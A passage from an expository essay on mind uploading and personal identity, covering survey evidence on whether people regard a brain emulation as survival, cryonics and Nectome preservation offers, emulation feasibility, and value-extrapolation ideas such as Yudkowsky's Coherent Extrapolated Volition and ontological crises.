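Dualism could equally lead someone to accept uploading as survival. A person who thinks of her mind as separable from her body can easily picture it moving to a computer, and the body-swap story is easy to follow for the same reason. If Latham and colleagues are right about the belief in featureless souls, that belief doesn't determine whether a soul would follow the memories, stay with the corpse or go somewhere else. They inferred the belief from the pattern of answers without asking anyone about souls, so we can't learn from the experiment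 where believers would expect a soul to go after a scan.

There is better evidence that people judge survival by memory than by souls, since they were less likely to say that a transplant patient survived if the memories were lost. But as Goldwater pointed out, a brain transplant doesn't separate the memories from the brain. Duplication does, and people's answers about it depend on how the story is told. As De Freitas and Rips retell Derek's story, he makes a single journey and gets a new body and brain on Venus. In that kind of story, 86 per cent said that the person goes where the pattern goes. In a story with a "copy", where scientists "kill" the original, 24 per cent did.

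The two stories are not a controlled comparison, because the first is about a stranger and the second is about the participant, the questions offer different answers, and the copy in the second story exists for a while beside the living original. Still, people who simply applied the pattern view would have said that the person survives as the copy in both stories, while those who simply tied survival to the living brain would have denied it in both. Many participants seem to have started by assuming that the person in the story carries on, then changed their minds if the story introduced another candidate for being that person or described a death.

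De Freitas and Rips describe a study by Finlay and Starmans (2022) about Tom, who receives donated brain tissue after an injury. Most participants agreed that his identity had changed when the donor's tissue replaced his whole brain, but not when it replaced three-quarters or less. This suggests that the public might find gradual replacement easier to accept than a scan, although the study was about human tissue, not electronics.

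### Reading the answers as preferences

In the table above, 24 per cent of people identified with the copy when given the first description, and 61 per cent did when given the last. Assuming that the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 people in every 100 would change their answer if given the other description. A company that sells uploads would therefore have a commercial reason to use the last description when asking customers what they regard as survival.

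The change would be large enough to alter decisions. The healthy woman with 40 years to live thought that an emulation had an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, and if she valued all her years equally, she needed a 40 per cent chance of surviving overall. Suppose that the style of a leaflet moved her confidence in being the emulation as far as the participants' answers moved. At 24 per cent, her overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.24, or 19 per cent, and she should refuse, but at 61 per cent it would be 49 per cent, and she should accept. The dying patient would accept whichever leaflet she read, because she needed only a small chance of surviving.

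People who change their answer when a story changes aren't always making a mistake. Latham and colleagues distinguish features of a story that could plausibly matter to survival from those that could not, such as the colour of someone's clothes. The revival of the original is a new fact, and a follower of Nozick is right to respond to it. But patients who prefer an operation with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent death rate are responding only to the wording, because both descriptions mean the same thing.

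The description from the copy's point of view is harder to classify. A realist about personal identity will call it irrelevant, because the copy would feel like the original person whether or not it was. On the attitude-dependent view, survival depends on whether a person can look forward to the copy's life as her own, and imagining that life from the inside may be how she finds out. The description could then help her discover a concern she already had, or it could temporarily give her a new one. So we can't remove the bias from the question without first taking a position on what survival is.

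There is no neutral vocabulary, either. If the doctor calls the emulation "you", he assumes that the patient survives, and if he calls it "the copy", he suggests that she doesn't.

Some answers may not express a settled view. In *Putting your money where your self is* (2020), Woike, Collard and Hood asked 1,525 people to divide compensation or an inheritance between the two people resulting from an accidental split. The paper reports a critic's worry that reactions to bizarre scenarios may reveal "heuristic getting-through-the-experiment strategies" and little about what people believe. The researchers reply that visual illusions are also unreal but still show how ordinary vision works. That is a fair defence of the experiments as psychology, but learning how people make a judgment, whether about distance or survival, doesn't establish that they want decisions to be based on it.

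The philosophy paper *Can thought experiments solve problems of personal identity?* argues that good experiments have to be objective, reliable and valid, and that many stories about personal identity fall short. A preference survey built on those stories has the same problem. If a patient might answer differently next week because a different nurse explained the scan, her first answer is poor evidence of what she wants.

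Even a stable answer about identity would not settle what people want done. Most participants who had to divide $100,000 between two successors split it evenly, but this doesn't show that they thought the successors were the same person, since parents also divide money evenly between their children. In another experiment, John Protzko and colleagues (2023) described two women whose brains were swapped and asked who could use a gym membership that one of them had paid for. Some participants chose the person with her mind, some chose the person with her body, and most chose both. Protzko told UC Santa Barbara Magazine's *Altered States* that lawyers may one day have to decide what happens to obligations after a head transplant or an upload. A lawyer could decide that an emulation may use the membership without knowing whether the original member survived.

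The experiments compared groups of people who had each read one version of a story, except when De Freitas and Rips revived the original person in the story. They show how much the percentages change between versions, but not which people would give the same answer to every version. One patient might refuse the scan however the doctor described it, while another might agree with whoever spoke to her last. If each were surveyed only once, their answers would look equally firm, and neither could correct her answer after a destructive scan.

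## What people close to brain preservation say and do

People who preserve brains for a living, or have arranged to have their own preserved, have usually thought about the subject for much longer than the people in the copying experiments, who had a few minutes to think about a story. Some have also spent a lot of money on it. They call the practice biostasis, which means keeping a body or brain intact after legal death in the hope that someone can one day revive the person. The best-known form is cryonics, which uses very low temperatures.

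A preserved person could be revived by repairing the brain in place, by taking it apart and rebuilding it, or by scanning it and running an emulation. People can therefore pay for preservation even if they think an emulation would be somebody else.

### Practitioners

McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed people who work in biostasis. Of the 46 people invited, 22 answered between April and June 2025. Most did research, and nearly three-quarters had been involved in the field for more than five years. The researchers asked them to imagine the best possible emulation of their own brain and say whether it would be genuine revival and allow their experience to continue. Respondents with no interest in being preserved could answer as a particular customer might.

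| Would it be revival, with continuity of experience? | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly or fully expect so | 13 | 59% |
| Lean towards yes | 3 | 14% |
| Unsure | 1 | 5% |
| Lean towards no | 1 | 5% |
| Mostly or fully expect not | 4 | 18% |

Sixteen of the 22 practitioners, or 73 per cent, at least leaned towards revival, whereas 27.5 per cent of the philosophers in the PhilPapers Survey chose survival. The gap is too large for the small number of practitioners to explain, but they were not a random sample. The researchers found them through their own contacts and among the speakers at a biostasis conference. Several of the researchers work for organisations that preserve people, and another, Michael Cerullo of the Brain Preservation Foundation, is the philosophical defender of branching. The practitioners' question also ruled out a botched emulation, which the philosophers' question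 did not.

People who think emulation is death presumably have less reason to join a field in which 15 of the 22 respondents expect it to be the first method of revival. Five practitioners still leaned against emulation. McKenzie and colleagues did not systematically ask for reasons, so the five could include people like the vet, who expects the emulation to feel nothing, and people like the woman with the twin. Some supporters may accept emulation only on hardware that works physically like a brain, which the question allowed for.

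One respondent remarked that "Identity is as identity does". A faithful emulation of an enthusiast would stay enthusiastic, but one of a doubter would be distressed to discover what it was, unless the doubter had already come to terms with the idea. If that is right, Phyllida's emulation might be miserable even if uploading had saved her.

McKenzie and colleagues also worry that someone else would own the operating system an emulation runs on, and might not have the emulation's interests at heart. They point out that this is more alarming for people who believe the emulation would be them. Some of the 16 might therefore refuse to be uploaded because they expect to survive as an emulation under someone else's control.

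### Cryonics customers and enthusiasts

Opinion among cryonicists in general is more evenly divided. Marty (2023), in *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, asked whether an emulation from a destructive scan would be "you" in the ways that mattered to the respondent, and about half said yes. Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* reports that the sample was 244 people, mostly from online cryonics communities. Marty's question is easier to say yes to than the PhilPapers question, because a follower of Parfit could do so without thinking that the emulation would strictly be the same person.

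About 45 per cent of Marty's respondents denied that anything non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. The other 55 per cent allowed it, which is close to the share who accepted uploading. Marty published only the totals, so we can't tell how many people did both. If the same people answered both questions, anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent of the sample could have accepted uploading and also allowed that something non-organic could be conscious.

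Marty also asked people how much they would care about future versions of themselves. He was baffled that 43 per cent claimed to care as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves that day. He wondered whether a 1 per cent chance of that emulation dying would really worry them as much as a 1 per cent chance of dying now. Some may have been stating a principle, that time and material make no difference, without checking whether they felt that way.

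In another question, Marty asked respondents to imagine waking from cryonic suspension in a healthy body and learning that somebody had scanned their brain in the meantime. Copies of their mind were now doing menial work, such as steering space probes. Of those who found this plausible, a third were very bothered by it. Marty regrets not asking whether they would have minded as much about copies of a stranger. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether they felt that they themselves had been enslaved or objected to slavery in general.

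Most people Marty has met on both sides consider the other side deluded or unsophisticated. Kenneth Hayworth, who co-founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, has blamed refusals on bad philosophy.

### LessWrong and its dissenters

Marty's impression is that rationalists, the people associated with the online community LessWrong, tend to accept uploading, while cryonicists outside those circles tend to reject it or at least worry enough to decline. He discussed it in person with Robin Hanson and the blogger Scott Alexander, and says both thought the case against uploading was too silly to debate. LessWrong has a reputation for computationalism, so this is what we would expect if computationalists are the people who accept uploading. However, we can't estimate what percentage of people accept it from one man's acquaintances, or from discussions on the site, where people who agree with the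 prevailing view have less reason to start an argument.

Those discussions are more useful for showing how a dissenter reasons. One poster regards copying a brain to a computer and destroying the body as death, but would accept connecting the brain to a computer that gradually takes over the thinking, until the biological part dies and the rest carries on. If this process is shortened to an instant, it becomes a destructive upload. Making a copy and killing the original a year later also becomes a destructive upload if the year is shortened to nothing, but this feels to the poster like death however long the delay. The poster can't say where between the gradual takeover and the delayed killing the verdict should change from survival to death.

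This is essentially the conflict between Chalmers's optimistic and pessimistic arguments. The poster clearly believes that a computer could continue a person's mind, so doubt about computationalism can't be why they refuse the scan.

Another discussion was about what to expect when going in for a scan. One participant would expect a 50 per cent chance of waking up as the emulation after a non-destructive scan, and almost 100 per cent after a destructive one. The 50 per cent is peculiar because both the original and the emulation will certainly wake up, and no random event decides which of them he will be. His opponent replied that on other plausible theories he was certain to walk out of the clinic in his old body, and that a prudent person would choose what turns out well on every theory. Like Agar's wager, this is an argument for refusing while in doubt, but the doubt is about identity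 instead of consciousness.

People who accept uploading also disagree about where the pattern may come from. In a comment on *Nectome all that I know*, a 2026 LessWrong post about a company that preserves brains, one person expected that a brain frozen without proper preparation would lose too much information. They thought a superintelligence could then build someone who matched the historical record, but that this would not be the same person. Another commenter asked why recordings of someone's life should be less valid evidence of what was in the brain. One of the biostasis practitioners suggested raising a clone on detailed records of the dead person's life, and asked whether that would bring the person back. If survival requires only the right information, there is no obvious reason the information must come from a brain. People who hold the pattern view could also require the right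 kind of causal link, but they would then need to explain why a scan provides one and a diary does not.

### Repair or upload

The cautious participant in the LessWrong discussion wanted cryonic revival instead of uploading, and many cryonicists picture themselves returning in a healthy biological body. He argued that no theory makes uploading better than revival, and some make it much worse. This is a good argument if both methods are available and equally likely to work. The practitioners did not consider them equally likely when they estimated the chance that each would ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025.

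| Method | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Repairing the brain in place | 23% |
| Rebuilding it with molecular machines | 53% |
| Emulation | 62% |

Suppose a woman must choose one method in advance, accepts these figures and thinks there is an even chance that an emulation would be her. Her chance of surviving is 0.62 × 0.5, or 31 per cent, with emulation, compared with 23 per cent with repair in place. She should prefer repair only if she puts the chance that an emulation would be her below about 37 per cent.

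Rebuilding looks better still, but may not satisfy someone who objects to copying. The machines would take the brain apart layer by layer, recording the position of every molecule. They could then put the original atoms back, or use different atoms to build a new body to the same pattern. The second method is very close to the teletransporter. Weber, who says a crumbled statue put back together is a replica, would have doubts about the first too. "Biological revival" therefore covers some procedures that a firm believer in the biological view ought to refuse.

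A preserved person can't be consulted when a revival method becomes available, so she has to leave instructions. Nectome, the company in the LessWrong post, plans to interview its clients about this before they die. If uploading arrives before biological revival, a client can ask to be uploaded or to wait. Waiting is also risky, and the practitioners on average put the probability that the organisation storing the client would fail at 33 per cent, and the probability that humanity would die out first at 32 per cent.

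### Whether a preserved brain holds enough

The microscopist refused the scan because she thought it would miss details her memories depend on. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about a version of her worry between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 were drawn from the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

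The researchers asked them to imagine a brain preserved under ideal conditions with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, in which chemicals lock the brain's molecules in place before cooling. The median estimate was a 40 per cent chance that someone could in theory build an emulation with the original's long-term memories, given a detailed map of that brain and many recordings of activity in other brains of the same species. The median rose to 62 per cent if scientists had also recorded that particular brain's activity before it was preserved.

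Respondents disagreed a good deal. Asked only whether at least some memories could be decoded, they gave estimates that clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, with a median of 41. About 70 per cent agreed that memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and their strengths, but respondents reached no consensus on how detailed a map would have to be. Memory specialists were somewhat more pessimistic about decoding, with a median of 30 per cent against 50 for the others, though the difference could have been due to chance.

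Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the conference group replied. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that uploading enthusiasts were overrepresented among the replies. If the dying patient replaces her 0.8 chance of an accurate emulation with the neuroscientists' 0.4 and keeps her other estimates, her total falls from 0.28 to 0.14. With recordings of her own brain, the total would be about 0.22. With four days to live, she would still have ample reason to choose preservation at either figure.

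Doctors are less hopeful. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival?* describes a follow-up survey of 334 doctors in the United States. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, their median estimate was a 25.5 per cent chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival.

### How far emulation has come

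None of these estimates means that anyone could do it soon. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field up to September 2025. Researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. In mice and humans, the largest pieces of brain mapped in enough detail to show every synapse were about a cubic millimetre. The human piece was less than a millionth of a brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Computer models of the worm reproduced some basic behaviours, and models of the fly predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. But nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, so nobody could test a model against everything a brain does. *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind*, published in October 2026, described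 uploading memories as something technologists were still exploring.

Money is another obstacle. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues also say that scientists do not yet know which biological details an emulation needs, and that the usual electron-microscope images contain very little information about molecules. Even the much easier problem of reading a single memory was still an open question in December 2025, when Middlebrooks put it to five experts in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?*

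The median neuroscientist gave an even chance of emulating a worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. Contributors to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a collection of expert forecasts, also expected human emulation to come late if at all, and probably after artificial general intelligence. Hanson had assumed the opposite order in 1994. The contributors thought AI could make human emulation happen sooner, so dates a century away are especially uncertain.

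Future Timeline (2026) reported a study in which Nectome's researchers preserved pig brains well enough to trace the connections between neurons in the samples they examined. They had to start pumping in preservative chemicals within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping.

### What people have paid for

Alcor and the Cryonics Institute, the two largest cryonics organisations, have each preserved about 250 people in roughly 50 years. According to *Nectome all that I know*, almost certainly fewer than 50 people are preserved worldwide each year. An older study, *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival*, counted about 300 people preserved and another 1,200 enrolled. The Cryonics Institute charges $28,000 to $45,000, according to Formosa Deportiva.

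Nectome's offers are closer to a market test of uploading, because it was founded with that purpose in mind.

| Date | Offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Place on a waiting list | $10,000, refundable |
| Spring 2026 | Preservation, standard price | $250,000 |
| Until the end of April 2026 | Preservation, early price | $100,000 |
| Until the end of April 2026 | Discount card | $20,000 |

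Nectome's brain preservation service was not yet for sale in 2018, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*, but Fortune (2018) reported 25 "paying customers". One was the investor Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, who said he assumed his brain would be uploaded to the cloud. Deposits totalled more than $200,000 by 3 April, according to Korosec (2018), in *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup*. A founder later spoke of 30 "early supporters" to whom he had promised nothing, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Controversial brain preservation company Nectome seeks second, more ethical, chance*. The deposits were refundable, so they show interest but not a commitment to undergo the procedure.

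The 2026 discount card takes 10 per cent off the price of preservation immediately and another 9 percentage points each year, so preservation is free after ten years. The customer who wrote the LessWrong post visited the company in March and bought two cards. He thinks uploading is the obvious use for a preserved brain, but buyers can resell the cards or give them to a dying parent, so one cannot tell from a sale what the buyer believes about identity.

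Choosing Nectome over ordinary cryonics is somewhat better evidence. Nectome's chemicals bind the brain's molecules together in a way no present technology can undo, so its clients are relying on emulation or on machines that could rebuild a brain molecule by molecule. A person who insisted on waking up with the same living brain would have little reason to pay for this procedure.

By spring 2026 Nectome had not preserved any human clients. It planned to begin the procedure immediately after a medically assisted death in Oregon, where the law requires a prognosis of less than six months. Its first clients will therefore be in much the same position as the dying patient, except that the scan might come a century later. Their answers about whether to upload or wait will be more informative than any survey, because somebody may act on them.

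### Why so few people sign up

About 38 per cent of the visitors to Thornton's website say they would upload when dying, but very few people pay for cryonics, the nearest thing available. The difference may be that the doctor in the imaginary case can run the emulation at once, while a cryonics customer gets only a preserved brain and the hope of being revived later.

Suppose a woman is certain that an accurate emulation would be conscious and would be her. She accepts the neuroscientists' estimate of a 40 per cent chance that a well-preserved brain contains enough information. She gives a 25 per cent chance that everything else will go right: she dies near the facility, the staff make no serious mistake, the organisation lasts and someone eventually revives her. Her overall chance is therefore 10 per cent. She might reasonably decide to leave the $100,000 to her children, even though she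 has no philosophical objection.

Her caution does not seem excessive given the practitioners' own estimates. On average, they gave a 38 per cent chance that even a perfectly executed procedure would fail to preserve enough, and a 36 per cent chance that death too far from a provider would ruin the attempt. These risks overlap, so we can't multiply them, but either could put off someone who fully accepts the pattern view.

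More ordinary obstacles also deter people. Grieving families have to persuade doctors, hospital managers and funeral directors to do something strange, and a husband who finds the idea grotesque may stop his wife from signing up. Even supporters put off joining so often that they have a word for it, "cryoprastinating", which Marty discussed in Clearer Thinking's *Freezing to (not) death* (2021).

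We therefore can't infer from low take-up how many people think uploading is death. We also can't assume that people with cryonics contracts think they would survive it, since only about half of Marty's respondents believed that a destructive upload would be them in the ways that matter.

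## Whether reflection would end the disagreement

If a client whose preserved brain is in storage left no instructions about uploading, or wrote them before she understood the choice, someone will have to work out what she would have wanted. Value extrapolation extends this to everyone by working out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, and acting on that instead of their present wishes. If enough reflection would bring everyone to the same opinion of uploading, we could treat the present disagreement as temporary.

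### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known proposal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but Yudkowsky calls box B his "volition" because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

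The AI would start from a model of each person's mind and predict how the person's wishes would change under four improvements. People would know more, so they would drop wishes that rest on false beliefs. They would think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. They would be more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, killing Steve is not part of his volition. Finally, they would have "grown up farther together", because people change each other's minds, and opinions formed alone would be a poor guide to what anyone would come to think.

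The AI would also ignore any desires a person would want it to ignore. It would then look for wishes that many extrapolated people agreed on. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, limits the AI to what most existing people would predictably want after such improvements. The method has to work for one person before it can combine many people's wishes, which raises further problems.

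The vet could accept the AI's predictions without changing his mind about emulations, since a model can predict his judgements whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky considers requiring that the models not be sentient, even if this makes them less accurate. He expects that if human judgement depended on something in living tissue that no computer could match, the AI would find it couldn't predict people, and the attempt would fail early and harmlessly.

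He has three rough measures of how clear a person's volition is, including spread and muddle. Spread is unpredictability, as when a patient would come to accept uploading in 60 per cent of the ways her reflection might go and refuse it in the other 40. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a patient would dread the scan if the doctor booked it but feel deprived of her life if he cancelled it.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. If the microscopist would agree to the scan as soon as someone showed her that it captured the missing chemical details, the distance is short. If she would agree only after long education and argument, it is medium. If she could not understand the conclusion however patiently anyone explained it, it is long.

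When spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the question open and call a programmer or shut down. He also suggests that distance should weaken the case for doing something to people much faster than it weakens a warning against it, though later in the essay he doubts that this rule belongs in the AI's starting design. He lists things that might shock us about a wiser future, including the possibility that everyone will be uploaded "whether they like it or not".

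### Why two sisters might disagree

Suppose the woman with the identical twin is called Ruth, and her sister Clara develops the same illness. Ruth refuses the scan because she thinks the emulation would be somebody else, but Clara accepts it. If an AI extrapolated both sisters' values, the result would depend on why they disagree, and there are three possible explanations.

One of them may be wrong about a fact. Ruth may not know that the emulation would keep her memories of the last few years, for example, or Clara may not know that she has a soul that will stay with her body. Extrapolation would correct either mistake if the AI knew the relevant fact. It could presumably find out about the memories, but it might know no more than anyone else about whether souls exist.

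Or Ruth and Clara may mean different things by "survive". Ruth may mean that a living brain goes on working, and Clara that someone with the right memories and character carries on. Both could then be right, since the scan stops the brain but preserves the memories and character. To test this, the doctor could ask them to discuss the scan without using "survive", "die", "me" or "the same person". If Ruth then wants what the scan offers, and had objected only to what Clara called it, their disagreement was about the word "survive" and not about the scan.

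The last possibility is that Ruth and Clara care about different things. Even after they stop using the disputed words, Ruth refuses because she wants her living brain to continue, and Clara accepts because she wants her memories and character to continue. On the attitude-dependent view, each may be right about whether she herself would survive. On other views, they could agree about who would survive and still want different things.

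| Diagnosis | Once they know all the facts | Once they also stop using "survive" | What extrapolation should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has a fact wrong | They agree | They agree | The same wish |
| They mean different things | They still seem to disagree | They agree | The same wish |
| They care about different things | They disagree | They disagree | Two different wishes |

Yudkowsky lists four sources of disagreement that extrapolation could remove. People guess differently about facts, solve problems badly, act on impulses that would matter less if they were better people, and make decisions they would not want an AI to count. The list omits lasting differences in what people care about, but he allows for them elsewhere. He accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent, and says the AI must not force an answer in that case.

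### Killed by bad philosophy

Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, argues for the first diagnosis and holds that the refuser is the one who is wrong. His essay begins with a man who has an aneurysm too deep in his brain for ordinary surgery. A doctor offers to cool his brain to 10°C and stop his blood for an hour, during which his neurons will not communicate. The man has read that the conscious self emerges from neural activity, so he decides that he could not come back from this, refuses, and dies of the aneurysm. Years later, his son hears that other patients have come through the operation and are living normally, and concludes that bad philosophy killed his father. Surgeons have really used this procedure since the late 1950s, and Hayworth expects our grandchildren to say the same about people who refused uploading.

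He thinks refusers confuse two selves. The "point of view" self is whatever a person is experiencing at the moment, while the "memory" self is the store of facts, past events, skills and habits of perception built up over a lifetime. Refusers feel that each moment of their experience has a special quality of being them, and that an emulation would lack it.

Hayworth argues there is no such quality. When Ken is happy, his experience is more like a happy John's than a sad Ken's. A man hiking alone could have a stroke that destroyed his understanding of speech and notice nothing until his wife spoke to him at home. Clive Wearing, who lost his memories of past events to brain damage, kept writing in his notebook that he had just become conscious for the first time, yet he could play the piano as if nothing were missing. Hayworth compares the sense of a unique momentary self to the impression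 that we see everything in front of us in fine detail. We see fine detail only in a patch about two thumbnails wide at arm's length, but we can look anywhere almost at once, so the whole scene seems sharp. Similarly, we can recall our past so quickly that it seems always present.

Hayworth then imagines an engineer called John who is about to step into a perfect copying machine. A researcher asks John which of the two resulting Johns he should jab with a pin, and John says it makes no difference. After the copying, when the researcher announces that he will jab John A, John A is afraid and John B is relieved. Hayworth thinks John's original answer was right, and that evolution has left us with an instinct to protect one particular body.

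Ruth can accept nearly all of this and still refuse. She wants her living brain to continue, but Hayworth offers a choice only between a self that is a momentary experience and one that is a store of memories. The patients who had the operation and the cooled patients in Wiley's argument all kept their brains, so their recovery doesn't show that anyone can survive the destruction of the brain.

Hayworth also weakens his charge against refusers near the end of the essay. He says that science gives us facts and not values, that each of us has to decide what to identify with, and that the weight we give to the two selves is "just personal preference". If so, a well-informed refuser may simply care about something else rather than be making a mistake.

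A critic of uploading could use Hayworth's method to argue that the accepters are mistaken. The critic could imagine a healthy woman of forty who uploads in 2110 because her friends have done it, and whose emulation goes home delighted. Her grandson later becomes convinced that people are living organisms. He says that bad philosophy killed his grandmother, because she wrongly believed that an excellent record of her would be her.

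The critic can explain the grandmother's error by evolution too. Until now, anyone who had your sister's memories also had her body, so natural selection did not favour people who could tell the two apart. We recognise people by their faces, their voices and what they remember. An emulation could reproduce all three, so her family would feel that she was back whether or not she was.

The critic can also use the copying machine to argue the opposite. Before the copying, John was applying a theory to a situation he had never been in, but afterwards both Johns know what it is like to have a duplicate. John B still cares about John A and offers to take the jab for him, but he worries about him as he would about a close brother, and is relieved for himself. If people judge better when they know more, as Yudkowsky assumes, perhaps we should trust the later reaction. That reaction counts against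 the idea that a person who understood copying would regard the future of everyone with his pattern as his own. It does not show that only the original is John, since whichever of them is the copy also identifies with his own new body.

Hayworth and the critic each explain where a feeling comes from, but evolution would probably have given us both feelings no matter what survival consists in. An AI that discounted Ruth's attachment to her body as an evolved bias would have to discount Clara's trust in memory for the same reason. It would then have less evidence about what either of them wanted, and would have learned nothing about which of them was right.

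### A hundred refusers

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how far better information might reduce refusal. Suppose 100 people refuse the scan. Each answers "no" to at least one of the four questions, on accuracy, consciousness, identity and wanting the life. Scientists then prove that emulations are accurate and conscious, and all 100 people accept the proof. The table shows each person's reasons before and after the proof.

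| Answers "no" on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 12 | 0 |
| Consciousness only | 18 | 0 |
| Accuracy and consciousness | 5 | 0 |
| Identity only | 25 | 40 |
| Accuracy and identity | 5 | 0 |
| Consciousness and identity | 10 | 0 |
| Wanting the life only | 15 | 19 |
| Consciousness and wanting the life | 4 | 0 |
| Identity and wanting the life | 6 | 6 |
| Still refuse | 100 | 65 |

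Of the 100, 54 had doubts about accuracy or consciousness before the proof, but only 35 of them change their minds. The other 19 had a second reason for refusing, which the proof does not affect. The share of refusers who object on grounds of identity rises from 46 per cent to 71 per cent, even though nobody has become more worried about identity. Progress in neuroscience could therefore make the remaining disagreement look more philosophical.

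Even 35 may be too high an estimate. A man who expects the emulation to feel nothing has no reason to ask whether it would be happy. Once he learns that it would have feelings, he may start to worry that someone will torture it. If seven of the 35 refuse for this reason, only 28 will sign.

Suppose that of the 40 who object only on grounds of identity, ten are wrong about some fact about identity and would accept if they knew it, ten use "survive" differently from the accepters but want what the scan offers, and 20 care about their living brains. Further reflection would persuade the first two groups, leaving 45 of the original 65. But if the critic of uploading is right about the facts, the first ten will go on refusing and some accepters will join them. We can't get the real proportions from the surveys and experiments, because researchers have not sorted refusers in this way.

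### Translating the wish to survive

The 20 who care about their living brains have at least worked out what they want to preserve. Many people have only a general wish to go on living, which may be too vague to determine whether they should upload.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) describes the same difficulty for machines. An ontology is an agent's model of what the world contains. Suppose a machine that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case its goal no longer refers to anything. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the machine can't plan until it has translated its goal into the terms of the new model.

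His method needs a function *U*, which gives the value of each state in the old model, and a translation *φ*, which turns each state *s* of the new model into the old state it most resembles, or a mixture of several. The value of *s* is then *U*(*φ*(*s*)). To choose *φ*, the machine also makes a translation from the old model to the new one, and looks for the pair of translations under which the two models' predictions about what will happen and what the machine will sense match most closely.

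De Blanc tries this on an agent that believes its corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five. The best translation his program found gives the right-hand end a value of 1 and every other square 0, which is what most people would expect.

A small change to the goal makes the answer less obvious. Suppose the agent wanted to stand on the third square from the left. In the old corridor, that was also the square next to the right-hand end, but in the new one these are two different squares. De Blanc's translation gives the square next to the end a value of 1 and the third square from the left about 0.5, so the agent would go to the square next to the end. But its old goal didn't determine which description mattered, because both had always referred to the same square. De Blanc's program also found several different translations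 when it started from different random points. He calls the method ad hoc and presents it as a first attempt.

Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) argues that people have a similar problem. We ordinarily divide the world into ourselves, other people and "dumb matter", and our wishes are about those things, but physics has no basic category called "self". Wei Dai compares us to a robot that collects loose change around the house. When a prankster replaces its model of the world with particle physics, the robot crashes because its goal refers to coins and it can no longer find any. People avoid this by keeping the everyday model and using physics only where they need it. Wei Dai doubts that this will work in a future with many copies of the same person or minds that have merged.

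Ruth's wish to survive might translate as a wish for her living brain to continue, for her memories and character to continue, or for both to continue together. Ordinary life satisfies all three wishes, so her past behaviour can't show which one she meant. If survival depends on a deep fact, such as the continued presence of a soul, that fact gives her wish one correct translation, even if she can't detect the fact. If there is no such fact, several translations may be equally faithful.

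Wei Dai also suggests that there may be no acceptable translation. People dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would want a principled method, and evolution may have left our thinking too jumbled for one to exist. A commenter on his post thought there were too many answers rather than too few, since very different new goals could all lead the robot to keep collecting change in its old surroundings. In either case, Ruth's wish would have no single original meaning for an AI to discover.

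Another commenter was more hopeful. They argued that because our picture of the world depends on the world in some definite way, we could combine the process that produces that picture with the process that produces our preferences, and apply the result to any new situation. This works well for apples, which people keep eating after they learn that apples are made of atoms. It works less well for uploading, because whether people picture the copy as themselves depends partly on how someone tells the story, as De Freitas and Rips found. The combined process would give Ruth different answers depending on which leaflet she had just read. The apple example fits a complaint in *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, that writers on this subject usually choose examples with fairly obvious solutions.

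### The order of the arguments

An AI could give an extrapolated Ruth every argument instead of one leaflet, but the result might depend on which argument she heard first.

Chalmers's optimistic and pessimistic arguments show how. They contradict each other, so anyone who hears both has to give up a premise.

Suppose Ruth hears the optimistic argument first. She becomes convinced that she would survive slow replacement and that the speed doesn't matter, and concludes that she would survive the scan. When she later hears about an original and an emulation existing side by side, she keeps her conclusion by deciding that people can branch. Now suppose she hears the pessimistic argument first and becomes convinced that an emulation is only a copy. When she later hears about gradual replacement, she keeps that conclusion by deciding, like Weber, that the new parts need time to become part of the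 old brain. In both cases she knows the same arguments and ends with a consistent view, but she accepts the scan in the first case and refuses it in the second.

Some people are swayed by whatever they heard last. Suppose Ruth's opinion is a number from 0 (certain refusal) to 1 (certain acceptance). Each argument she hears moves her opinion halfway to its conclusion. She starts at 0.5 and agrees to be uploaded if she ends above 0.5.

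| Order | After the first argument | After the second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, then pessimistic | 0.75 | 0.375 | Refuse |
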